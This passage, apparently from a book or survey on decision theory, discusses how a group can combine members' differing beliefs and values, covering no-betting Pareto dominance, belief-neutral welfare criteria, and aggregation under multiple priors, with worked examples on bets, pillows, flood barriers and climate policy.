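Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, see no reason why the same theorem should answer both what a group should value, which is an ethical question, and what it should believe, which is a question about evidence. One way to separate the two questions is to apply the restricted principle only when the group also shares the members' probabilities. The group's utility must then still be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the principle does not constrain the group's beliefs. If the members give an event probability one half and the group does not, the principle does not apply to that event, so the first step of the earlier proof fails.

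This version still has the problem from the urn example. In an example from Pivato and Tchouante, two members and a planner receive different private information, and each ends up 75% sure of the same event. All three would bet on it. But if any two of them shared their information, they would learn that the event did not occur.

Pivato and Tchouante's main proposal relies on events to which people with very different beliefs must assign almost the same probability. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why we can give odds for a roulette wheel without understanding its motion in detail. Suppose the river's level will be between 0 and 1 metre. Ann's probability density for a level of x is 2x, so she expects high water, while Bob's is 2(1 − x). The table shows the probability each of them assigns to a given decimal digit of the level being 0.

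| Digit | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Third | 0.0991 | 0.1009 |

Both probabilities approach 0.1, as would those of anyone else with a smooth density. Sets of digits have other probabilities, so bets on later and later digits can approximate any lottery.

Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to series of acts that depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. A member prefers one series to another if, from some point on, every act in it is better than the corresponding act in the other, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. If all members prefer the same series, the group must not prefer the other. If all members rank at least one pair of lotteries the same way, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with non-negative weights. The result also covers members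 who use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

The condition does not limit the group's beliefs, since everyone's beliefs give the same answer in the limit. For the same reason, private information makes no difference. If Ann learned that the level would be above half a metre, her probability for a late digit would still be close to 0.1. No gauge can read the thousandth decimal of a river's level, so nobody could actually choose these acts, but they are a device for working out the group's values.

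Pivato and Tchouante add a separate condition for beliefs. It applies to pairs of acts with the same two possible outcomes, when all members and the group rank those outcomes the same way. If every member prefers one act to the other, the group must too. When everyone maximizes expected utility, this condition holds exactly when the group's probability is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with no negative weights. But a prize for an even number of white balls is an act with two outcomes, so the condition applies to the urn example and gives the wrong answer there. A group whose members may have private information can adopt only the condition on values and choose its probabilities in some other way.

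## Telling bets from real improvements

The restricted Pareto principle gives no weight to members' agreement about an act if they dispute the probabilities involved. This is harsh on people who trade with each other, because it ignores agreement on bets and also on many exchanges that the parties would still want if they had the same beliefs. Several economists have therefore looked for tests that disregard an agreement only if it depends on the difference in beliefs.

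### A belief that would suit everyone

Gilboa and colleagues introduce their test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* with three small exchanges. In the first, Ann and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Ann likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so Ann takes both apples and Bob takes both bananas.

In the second exchange, Ann and Bob each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bob thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bob will get both if it does not. Each expects 2/3 × $2 = $1.33 from the deal, so if they care only about expected money, both prefer it to keeping a dollar.

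The same equations describe both exchanges, with the two possible oil prices in place of the two fruits. But only the oil deal depends on beliefs, and no probability shared by Ann and Bob would make both expect to gain from it. If both thought oil would cost more than $100 with probability p, Ann would expect to gain only if p were above ½, and Bob only if p were below ½.

The third exchange also involves a disagreement, this time about whether a company will succeed. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but is unwilling to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who cares only about expected money, puts the chance at 0.3. He provides the $1 million in return for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. His expected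 gain is 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.65 million. Agnes gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. Both would also want the deal if they agreed on the chance of success, as long as it was above about 18%.

One option *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if everyone affected by the change prefers the first option given their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all still prefer it. The start-up passes this test, but the oil deal fails. The duel also fails, because each man would need a chance of winning above 5/6, and no single belief can give both men that chance.

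This test is more lenient than Mongin's argument from reasons. Suppose the people of L who hope the bridge will transform their country would find it at least slightly convenient even if little changed. Then everyone would favor the bridge if they all believed that little would change, so it passes the test, even though its support is a standard case of spurious unanimity.

### What fails the test

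Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every set of non-negative weights on the utilities of the people affected, the weighted total rises in at least one state. We can therefore rule out a change by finding one set of weights for which the total never rises, without checking every possible belief. With equal weights, Ann and Bob's total is $2 before and after the oil deal, whatever the price of oil, which rules out the deal. In the start-up, both parties gain if the company succeeds, so the total rises in that state under any weights.

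The proof treats the question as a game between two players. The first picks a state, the second picks a person, and the first wins whatever that person gains from the change in that state. A shared belief under which everyone expects to gain is a random strategy for the first player that has positive expected winnings whichever person the second picks. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a strategy exists exactly when the first player could expect to win after learning the odds with which the second picks each person, whatever those odds are. The odds are the weights, so the first player can expect to win exactly when the weighted sum of people's gains is positive in at least one state.

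In the paper, a *bet* is an exchange that only redistributes existing wealth among people whose wealth did not previously depend on the state. No bet passes the test if nobody likes risk. Risk-averse or risk-neutral people accept a gamble only if it raises their expected wealth. To pass, a bet would therefore have to raise everyone's expected wealth under a single shared belief, which is impossible because total wealth stays the same.

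Some trades fail the test although the parties were already exposed to risk. A second theorem links these trades to betting by showing that an observer who sees such a trade and knows the traders' utilities can design a bet that at least two of them would accept, at some stake, even if they were fully insured. The observer can do this without knowing their beliefs and can keep a fee. A trade that passes doesn't give the observer enough information to design such a bet, because people with identical beliefs might have made it.

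The test does not require knowing anyone's beliefs, as long as the parties enter the exchange willingly. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* shows that linear programming can quickly check whether a shared belief exists.

### Beliefs that nobody finds plausible

Because any belief will do, a change can pass on the strength of one that all the members reject. Suppose Ann and Bob have 2 units of income each and can put them into a joint project with these payoffs:

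| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bob | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Ann is certain of state 1 and Bob is certain of state 2, so both want the project. If the three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, so the project passes the test, even though both are sure that state 3 will not happen. We could make any bet pass by adding an imaginary state in which it benefits everyone enormously. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that users of the test must therefore choose the states carefully. Gilboa and colleagues still allow the test to use beliefs that no member holds, because when members disagree, at least one of them is wrong and all of them may be.

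*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) also requires the shared belief to match the members' probabilities for every event on which they agree. Ann and Bob agree that state 3 has probability zero, so the project now fails.

Qu's example is a bet on what is inside a pillow. Ann and Bob both give a 0.1 chance to goose down, which would make the pillow a valuable limited edition. Ann gives ordinary feathers 0.1 and polyester 0.8, and Bob gives them 0.8 and 0.1. After side payments, resale and the cost of the pillow, each makes $30 if it contains goose down. If it contains polyester, Ann wins $10 and Bob loses $100. If it contains ordinary feathers, Bob wins $10 and Ann loses $100. Each expects to make 0.1 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = $1.

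If goose down has a probability of 0.1, their combined expected loss is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 60 = $75, so at least one of them has an expected loss under any belief that Qu's test permits. The original test allows the bet, because both would expect to gain if the probabilities were 0.7 for goose down, 0.2 for feathers and 0.1 for polyester. Qu's verdict is easier to defend here, because their disagreement about feathers is no reason to distrust their shared belief about goose down. But a regulator who applies Qu's test has to find out what the parties believe.

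### Judging a change by every member's belief

Gabrielle Gayer joined Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler to compare their test with a stricter one, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires everyone affected by a change to prefer it under their own beliefs and under the beliefs of each of the others. The idea is that people who trade in good faith should not enter a deal they think is bad for the other party.

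The two tests give different results for a variant of the start-up example. Ada has no money to lose but will have to work sixteen hours a day for three years, which we suppose costs her the equivalent of $2 million. She gains from the deal only if the chance of success is above 2/4.5, or about 44%. At her own estimate of 0.9, both she and her investor, Babbage, would want the deal, so it passes the no-betting test. At Babbage's estimate of 0.3, her expected loss is $0.65 million. He is glad to invest but thinks the deal is bad for Ada, so it fails the unanimity test.

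Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, also use every member's beliefs, but do not require the members to prefer the change. Their planner knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted but not whose. The planner therefore treats every weighted average of the members' beliefs as reasonable and looks for conclusions that hold under all of them.

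Their example is a story about two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson, who disagreed about what was inside another pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it had a natural filling, while Wilson put the chance at 10%. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, since they had to cut it open to find out. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. Yet whoever is right, the bet only moves $100 from one to the other and destroys a $50 pillow.

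Their *belief-neutral* criterion has two versions. In one, the planner has fixed weights for the members' utilities and ranks one option above another if its expected weighted total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. If the weights are equal and members care only about expected money, the pillow bet lowers the expected total by $50 under every belief.

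The other version needs no weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. This alternative can differ from one belief to another. If Stiglitz is right about the odds, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Wilson to him, so both would be better off if Wilson paid him $80 and they left the pillow intact. If Wilson is right, both would be better off if Stiglitz paid Wilson $80 instead.

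### The verdict on the cake bet

Ann and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake fails the no-betting test. A whole cake is worth 30 to each and half a cake 20, so Ann prefers the bet to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. But the test does not rank the split above the bet either, because both prefer the bet.

The belief-neutral criterion goes further and ranks the split above the bet. With equal weights, the bet yields a total utility of 30 and the split yields 40, whatever the colour, so the split is better under every belief. The same ranking holds as long as Ann's share of the total weight is between 7/24 and 17/24, or roughly 29% and 71%. With a larger share for Ann, the bet is better under her belief and worse under Bob's, so the criterion leaves the two options unranked.

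The version without weights also rejects the bet. Under Ann's belief, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that gave Ann the whole cake with an 80% chance and otherwise split it would be worth 28 to her and 4 to him. Under every mixture of their beliefs, a similar lottery is better than the bet for both of them. No alternative improves on the split for both of them under any shared belief. A group that adopts the belief-neutral criterion would therefore have to reject the bet, even though it is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense.

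### When every member disagrees with every state

In the cake example, both members prefer the bet, but a group that weights them equally prefers the outcome of the split in both states. The Pareto principle therefore conflicts with state-by-state dominance, which requires the group to choose the split. State-by-state dominance seems right about the duel, which lowers the two men's total utility whoever wins. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) gives a case where it is less attractive.

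A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study, up to a PhD, for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child's utility is the number of years they spend at university. Both children pessimistically put their own chance of winning at one third, so each expects about 2.7 years from the contest and prefers the certain three. But whoever wins, the contest yields eight years in total and the two shorter degrees yield six. State-by-state dominance therefore favours the contest, even though both children prefer the shorter degrees.

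Ceron and Vergopoulos conclude that neither principle should always prevail. They require the group to follow a preference only if all the members share it and the group also considers the preferred option's outcome at least as good in every state. Together with standard axioms such as independence, this condition means that the group ranks acts by

V(f) = γ Σᵢ aᵢEᵢ[uᵢ(f)] + (1 − γ) E₀[u₀(f)],

where γ is between 0 and 1. The first part is the own-belief weighted sum. The second is the expected utility of a planner with probabilities of its own, whose utility function u₀ must be the weighted sum of the members' utilities unless γ is zero.

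Suppose the members have equal weights. If each duellist is 85% sure of winning, the group forbids the duel when γ is below 20/21. It pays for both degrees when γ is above 3/4, so any γ between 3/4 and 20/21 gives the answer most people would probably want in both cases. By the same formula, the group takes the cake bet whenever γ is above 5/12, which includes every value in that range.

This compromise is sensitive to overconfidence. If the duellists are each 95% sure of winning, γ must be below 0.74 to stop them, and no value then both forbids the duel and pays for both degrees. The men become harder to stop as their beliefs become more contradictory. Nor can the group return to either principle in full and keep some of the other. If the members' tastes are sufficiently diverse, the full Pareto principle requires γ to be 1, and full state-by-state dominance requires it to be 0, unless all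 members with positive weight share the same probabilities. (For the Pareto principle, the planner must share them too.)

### People who do not maximize expected utility

So far, a shared belief has meant a single probability function. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) extends the test to people who consider several probability functions possible and judge an option by its lowest expected utility across them.

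Suppose Ann and Bob have made the oil deal but then lose confidence in their forecasts and want to cancel it. No single probability would make both of them gain from cancelling. But if both consider every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 possible and judge the deal by its worst case, each values their side at 0.4 × $2 = $0.80. Both would rather have a dollar for certain, so their shared uncertainty justifies cancelling.

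Shared beliefs are a less reliable sign of a sound trade if people distort probabilities. In *rank-dependent utility*, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes, so a person may overweight the chance of the best one. Suppose Ann and Bob have $10 each and agree that a coin is fair, but Bob treats an even chance of winning as if it were 0.6. He pays Ann 50 cents to take the other side of a $5 bet. She expects to have $10.50 on average, and he values his position at 0.6 × 14.50 + 0.4 × 4.50 = $10.50. Both prefer the bet to no bet, although they agree about the coin.

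*(No-)Betting Pareto Optima Under Rank-Dependent Utility* shows that when two people of this kind divide a fixed total, whether the Pareto-optimal divisions avoid betting depends only on how the two weight probabilities, not on how quickly extra money loses its value for them. In *Betting Under Common Beliefs*, Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) find that adding one such person to an economy of expected utility maximizers can make betting Pareto-optimal, even though everyone starts from the same beliefs. A test for conflicting beliefs therefore cannot detect these bets.

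### Voting rules

Members can also bet against each other when they choose a voting rule, as the two camps did when both supported a two-thirds rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* measures a rule's value to a member by the probability that the outcome matches that member's preference. If this probability is at most one half for every member, all of them would do at least as well under the opposite rule, which reverses every decision. A rule is *robust* if, under every probability distribution the group considers possible, at least one member's probability exceeds one half. When these distributions are all the mixtures of the members' beliefs, robustness is the belief-neutral criterion applied to the choice between a rule and its opposite.

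Suppose nine people use a two-thirds rule, and on every issue five of them, chosen at random, want change. Every motion fails because it needs six votes, so each person gets their way only 4/9 of the time. The opposite rule would raise this to 5/9. If the group has to allow for every possible distribution of preferences, the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules with non-negative weights that can never produce a tie. With an odd number of voters who all count equally, only simple majority rule is robust. With an even number, no rule that treats everyone alike is robust, but majority rule with a casting vote is.

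If a rule had to be good for the members as judged by their own beliefs, whatever those beliefs were, only dictatorship would qualify. This is because, under any other rule, every member could be certain of facing the one situation in which they lose.

### Overriding the members

No-betting Pareto dominance ranks one option above another only if everyone affected prefers it. By itself, then, it does not replace people's wishes with somebody else's judgement, which is one objection to such tests. It removes the argument that a bet should be allowed because it makes everybody better off, but other arguments remain, including the members' right to make their own mistakes.

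The objection is stronger if a regulator forbids whatever fails the test. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal to present a belief under which none of them loses. The regulator would supply standard utility functions, with more risk aversion for a pension fund than for a hedge fund. Gilboa and colleagues make no firm policy recommendation, but they think the case for such limits is strongest when institutions manage other people's money. Like Nehring's trustees, such institutions cannot claim a right to make mistakes.

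A regulator who examined deals one at a time could still allow a bet. In this example from *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Ann is certain that state 1 holds and Bob is certain that state 2 holds. The table shows their utilities.

| | Ann, state 1 | Ann, state 2 | Bob, state 1 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first deal | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| After the second deal | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

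Ann and Bob would both favor the first deal if they shared a probability for state 1 between 1/3 and 2/5, and the second if they shared one between 3/5 and 2/3. No shared probability would make both favor the two deals together, because Ann would need it to be above ½ and Bob below ½. Deals that each pass this test can add up to a bet only because they change the total in each state. If every deal only redistributes that total, people who start without risk cannot build up a bet this way, because their first deal would already be a bet.

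Cres and Tvede's *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* proves a more general result against regulation of this kind. It proposes three properties for a regulatory policy and shows that only laissez-faire has all three. One of the properties concerns when a regulator should not object to either of two trades taken separately. Anyone who wants to regulate bets therefore has to reject at least one of them.

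The belief-neutral criterion can override the members' unanimous preference by ranking an option below one that they all like less. Brunnermeier and his coauthors call this "collective paternalism" and defend it partly by pointing to its limits. The criterion detects only losses that result from disagreement, so a planner cannot use it to criticize one investor who puts everything into a single stock.

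They also require evidence that beliefs are distorted. For example, some people invest heavily in their own employer or industry and tend to lose money on it. Mistaken beliefs are the likely explanation, because protecting themselves against a bad year at work would require investing elsewhere, and using inside knowledge would make them money on average. For the pillow bet, the planner could ask the two men whether they were betting for fun.

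Another defence extends the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Stiglitz expects to gain $35 from the bet and Wilson to lose $85, while Wilson expects to gain $35 and Stiglitz to lose $85. Each therefore accepts a bet that he expects to hurt the other more than it helps himself. The case for calling this harm is weaker than usual, because the supposed victim has agreed to the bet and expects to profit. One of the three authors disagrees with calling the effect an externality.

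They set aside people who start from different prior probabilities and focus on errors in how people process information. In the cake example, Critch assumes that Ann and Bob have already heard each other out and still disagree. The calculation shows that the bet lowers their total utility, but without evidence that one of them has made an error, this criterion does not justify the planner in overruling them.

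### Options left unranked

Both tests leave many pairs of options unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues give a variant in which Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. At Wilson's odds, cutting it open has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85. At Stiglitz's odds, with a 10% chance of poison, it has an expected loss of $35. The criterion ranks neither option above the other, and they advise the planner not to intervene in such cases.

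That advice suits a market, where people can go on trading without the planner. It is less useful to a council that must either build a flood barrier or leave the river as it is, because either way the council decides for everyone. Gilboa and colleagues similarly intend the no-betting test for exchanges that people can make or refuse individually. For a collective choice such as whether to use nuclear power, they recommend a complete ranking based on averaged probabilities and utilities.

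Facts that the members agree on can settle some cases that the criterion would otherwise leave open. For example, motorists may all know the average accident rate, but each may believe that their own risk is lower. If the planner considers only beliefs that match the agreed average, the criterion can support a law requiring seat belts, even though every driver expects to gain little from wearing one.

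Other criteria rank all options by judging them more cautiously. As Gilboa and colleagues describe it, the criterion of Blume and colleagues assigns the planner and each member a set of possible beliefs, then scores an option by the lowest expected utility any member has under any of those beliefs. If these sets contain every probability of a red cake from 0.1 to 0.9, the even split scores 20 and the bet scores 3.

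## Giving the group a set of probabilities

Councillors who cannot agree on the chance of a flood could say only that it lies between 10% and 90%. They would then be using a *prior set*, a collection of probability functions (*priors*) used in place of a single one. An individual can have a prior set too. Ann may find any chance of a flood from 40% to 80% plausible and have no opinion about which is right.

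An agent with a prior set needs a rule for choosing. Suppose building the flood barrier lowers the town's utility by 3 whether or not there is a flood, and a flood without the barrier lowers it by 10. Building is better if the chance of a flood is above 0.3. Truman Bewley proposed a rule under which an agent prefers one act to another only if every prior in the set favours it. A council with the prior set [0.4, 0.6] therefore prefers to build, while a council with the set [0.1, 0.9] has no preference. Bewley preferences satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts.

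The *maxmin* rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. With the set [0.1, 0.9], doing nothing scores −9 and building scores −3, so the council builds. The rule ranks all acts, but it violates the independence axiom because it favors hedging. Suppose one bet wins a prize if there is a flood, and another wins the same prize if there is no flood. Each has a lowest winning probability of 0.1. A fair coin toss between the two bets wins with probability 0.5 whatever the chance of a flood, so a maxmin agent values the toss five times as much as either bet.

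### When the members' sets overlap

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (*Robust Social Decisions*, 2016) give the group and all its members Bewley preferences, and require the group to prefer an act whenever every member does. Suppose Ann's priors for a flood range from 0.4 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.2 to 0.6. The group can meet this requirement by using the overlap, 0.4 to 0.6, and a weighted sum of their utilities. If Ann prefers an act under all her priors and Bob prefers it under all of his, both prefer it under every prior in the overlap, so it also has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities under each of those priors, whatever the weights.

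The group cannot use priors outside the overlap if both members have positive weight. When only Ann's banana is at stake, she considers a bet on a flood at least as good as a spinner with a 0.4 chance of winning, and no better than one with a 0.8 chance. Bob is indifferent, so the group must agree with her, and all its priors must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. By the same reasoning, bets on Bob's banana show that they must also lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

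The general theorem assumes that for each member there is a pair of outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The group then respects every unanimous preference if and only if

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, and P₀ lies inside the prior set of every member whose weight θᵢ is positive.

Here P₀ is the group's prior set, γ is a constant, and the weights are non-negative and not all zero.

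Overlapping ranges of probabilities help because the members no longer want to bet against each other. If Ann gets the banana in a flood and Bob gets it otherwise, each now puts their own chance of getting it between 0.4 and 0.8. Neither definitely prefers this to a fair coin toss for the banana, so the group has no unanimous preference to follow.

The Pareto violation returns if Ann's set is [0.6, 0.9] and Bob's is [0.1, 0.3]. Even with a 10% risk that the banana spoils, Ann sees a chance of at least 0.54 and Bob sees one of at least 0.63, so both prefer the river bet to the coin. A group that weights them equally values the river bet at 0.45 and the coin at 0.5 under any prior. Other positive weights lead to other violations, so the group has to give Ann or Bob zero weight.

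Danan and his coauthors apply the theorem to climate policy. Suppose the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under a policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission can then respect both governments' preferences by considering only chances between 40% and 50%. Such overlaps are likely when people have different but consistent pieces of evidence, or start from a common model that they don't fully trust.

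The Commission ends up more certain than either government. In the extreme case, a member has a single probability. If Ann thinks the chance of a flood is exactly 0.5, the group must use 0.5 alone or give her no weight. If Ann and Bob each have a single probability and the two differ, giving the group a set of probabilities doesn't help, because Danan and colleagues show that the group must still copy one of them. Avoiding the original impossibility therefore depends on the members being unsure of the probabilities themselves.

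### Agreement between members with the same tastes

If the French range were 10% to 30%, the Commission would have no overlap to use. Danan and his coauthors therefore consider a weaker condition, the *common-taste* Pareto principle. It applies only to acts whose outcomes all members value the same way, except for the unit and zero point of their utility scales. For example, if everyone prefers a dry high street to a ruined one, the principle applies to acts that can lead only to those two outcomes.

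This principle holds if and only if the group's utility is again a weighted sum and P₀ lies inside the *convex hull* of the members' sets. The convex hull contains every weighted average of priors that at least one member finds plausible. The theorem requires only one pair of outcomes that all members rank the same way. With the narrower French range, the Commission may consider any probability of severe warming from 10% to 60%. Both governments think a bet that pays a prize if warming is severe is at least as good as a spinner that pays the same prize with a 10% chance, and no better than one that pays it with a 60% chance, so the Commission must too.

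The group can choose a single prior from the hull, which is linear pooling when each member has a single probability. It can also use the whole hull, as Brunnermeier and his coauthors do in their belief-neutral criterion. When the members' sets overlap, the principle guarantees less than the stronger one. If Ann's set is [0.4, 0.8] and Bob's is [0.2, 0.6], the group could use 0.2 alone, which Ann finds implausible, and ignore the range from 0.4 to 0.6 that they both accept.

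### How hedging brings the impossibility back

A group that must always reach a decision may prefer maxmin to Bewley's rule, but maxmin creates a new kind of disagreement. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2008), by Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud, shows that a group cannot in general combine the preferences of maxmin members, even when they all have the same set of priors.

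*Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) shows why with an example that can be adapted to the banana. Ann and Bob both have the set [0.25, 0.75] for the probability of a flood. If Ann gets the banana in a flood and Bob gets it otherwise, each has a worst-case chance of 0.25. Both would rather toss a coin for it, even with a 10% risk that it spoils, because the coin gives each of them a 0.45 chance.

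| | Ann's worst case | Bob's worst case | Group, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| River bet, no spoilage | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss, 10% spoilage | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The group prefers the river bet because somebody gets the banana in either state, so the uncertainty doesn't matter to it. Ann fears a dry winter and Bob fears a flood, so each prefers the coin as protection, which Danan and his coauthors call *spurious hedging*. The group could respect Ann and Bob's shared preference by adding up the members' worst-case values, but it would then choose the coin even though the river bet gives a higher total in every state.

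They also describe a country that must decide whether to pay for a mechanism to protect its fish stocks against warmer water. The technology industry wants the contract, and the fishing industry wants protection against the worst case. If a treaty let the fishing industry use a neighbour's safe waters after a large temperature rise, it would no longer need the mechanism as a hedge and would oppose it. The fishing industry's support can therefore change with the other insurance it has, even when its prior set and tastes stay the same.

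Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, extends the impossibility far beyond maxmin. The theorem covers members and groups that

- rank all acts consistently and continuously,
- prefer an act that does better in every state, and
- use expected utility when the odds are known.

Most standard models of attitudes to uncertainty fit this description. If for each member there is a pair of lotteries that matters only to that member, strong Pareto is possible only when all members maximize subjective expected utility and share the same probabilities.

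A table with a row for each state and a column for each member shows where the restriction comes from. The Pareto principle lets the group take account of a column only through that member's own valuation of it. State-by-state dominance means that a row can matter only through the group's valuation of what happens in that state. Together these conditions force the group to add up the cells, weighting each one by a number for its row times a number for its column. Each member's valuation must then be a sum over the states too, which rules out a preference for hedging. The row numbers are the same for everyone, so the members must have the same beliefs. Zuber notes that letting the group's values vary with the state does not help members who depart from expected utility.

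Bewley's rule avoids spurious hedging, since neither Ann nor Bob prefers the coin under every prior in [0.25, 0.75]. But it treats a prior as either plausible or not, and Nakamura shows that the good news about overlaps depends on this sharp division. In his model, each member has a function c that measures how implausible a prior is, with c(p) = 0 for the most plausible priors. The member considers f at least as good as g if, for every prior p,

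expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

The less plausible a prior is, the further f can fall short under it. Bewley's rule is the special case in which c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Nakamura proves that if a group respects every unanimous preference, c₀(p) must be at least θᵢcᵢ(p) for every member i and every prior p. The group must find some prior most plausible, and c₀ is zero there, so every member with positive weight must find that prior most plausible too. If Ann finds a 0.51 chance of a flood most plausible and Bob finds 0.49 most plausible, one of them must have zero weight, even if both take every chance of a flood seriously to some degree.

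A critic could reject the model because its preferences need not be transitive. An act's shortfall can be tolerable in each of two successive comparisons but intolerable when the two are combined. Nakamura replies that graded plausibility requires giving up transitivity or independence, and that an agent in this model who satisfies either one satisfies both and has Bewley preferences. If only the group's preferences must be transitive, its priors must still come from those that all members with positive weight find most plausible. A council that wants to use the overlap between its members' ranges should therefore ask whether each member regards all the figures in their own range as equally plausible.

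### Pareto conditions that a maxmin group can keep

Maxmin groups can do better if their members share values. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2011), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, study a decision-maker and a panel of experts who all use maxmin with the same utility function but different prior sets. They prove that the decision-maker satisfies a natural Pareto condition exactly when the decision-maker's prior set can be built from the experts' sets using some set Λ of weightings of the experts. The decision-maker's set then consists of all the averages formed by taking one prior from each expert and applying a weighting from Λ.

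If Ann's set is [0.4, 0.8] and Bob's is [0.2, 0.6], and Λ contains only equal weights, the decision-maker's set is [0.3, 0.7]. If Λ contains all weightings, the set is [0.2, 0.8]. An act's value is the lowest weighted average of the experts' worst-case values over all weightings in Λ. The decision-maker therefore never goes against a unanimous preference between any two acts, because if every expert gives f a higher worst-case value than g, every weighted average is also higher for f.

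*Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* considers rules that work for every possible panel and value an act using only the experts' values for it. Among these, only the rule with a set of weightings satisfies the standard Pareto principle.

Shiri Alon and Gabi Gayer (2016) allow different tastes, but in their model each member has a single probability function and only the group uses maxmin. Danan and colleagues report that Alon and Gayer keep the unanimity Pareto principle, which requires the group to follow a preference only if all members hold it under every member's beliefs. A group satisfies this principle if its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its priors are averages of their probability functions. When all members prefer f to g under all of these beliefs, the weighted sum has a higher expected value for f under every average of the beliefs,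 so the worst case for f is at least as good as the worst case for g.

Crès and his coauthors keep the whole ex ante Pareto principle but assume that all members have the same values. Alon and Gayer allow values to differ and drop the requirement that the group follow unanimous preferences when those depend on differences in belief. Their group need not approve the duel, for instance, since each man would want to avoid it if he held the other's beliefs.

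### Members who reserve judgement

Members with Bewley preferences may agree that they cannot judge one option at least as good as another. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (December 2025) studies a condition called Pareto\*, under which the group must respect such agreement: if no member considers f at least as good as g, the group must not either. For members who can compare everything, this is the Pareto principle for strict preferences, but it requires more when members are undecided.

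Kurata and Nakamura's example has two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Reform, for Ann | 30 | −70 |
| Reform, for Bob | −70 | 30 |

Ann and Bob both think the chance of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she does not consider the status quo at least as good. At 0.2, Bob also expects 10, so he does not either. Pareto\* therefore forbids the group to consider the status quo at least as good as the reform. Yet in both states one of them gains 30 from the reform and the other loses 70, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo under any prior.

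Ann and Bob share a set of priors, but they rely on opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that their agreement is spurious. They assume that for each member there is a pair of outcomes that matters only to that member. They prove that Pareto\* then lets the group give weight to more than one member only if the members given weight all share a single probability function, not just a set of priors.

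They then apply the condition only when tastes agree. Suppose both politicians get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so that it is worthwhile only if the chance of A is at least 0.7. Ann's set is [0.6, 0.8] and Bob's is [0.2, 0.3], so neither finds the reform worthwhile under all their priors. Under the convex-hull theorem, the group could still use 0.8 alone and adopt the reform, but the restricted version of Pareto\* does not allow this.

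This version holds if and only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and, whichever prior is picked from each member's set, the group's set contains some weighted average of those priors. In the example, a single prior anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 is enough. But if Ann and Bob shared the set [0.2, 0.8], the same prior could be picked for both. Averaging it with itself gives the same prior, so the group's set would have to include every prior in that range. If the group also satisfied the common-taste Pareto principle, its set would have to be exactly [0.2, 0.8].

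This is reasonable for a panel that reports what its members know, because a panel should not sound more certain than any of its members. It is harder to accept for a council that has to act. If the members' tastes agree and none of them can compare two options, the restricted condition forbids the council from ranking the options, since a ranking would endorse one of them. A member who cannot choose may also be happy for someone else to do so.

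### The case for leaving probabilities indeterminate

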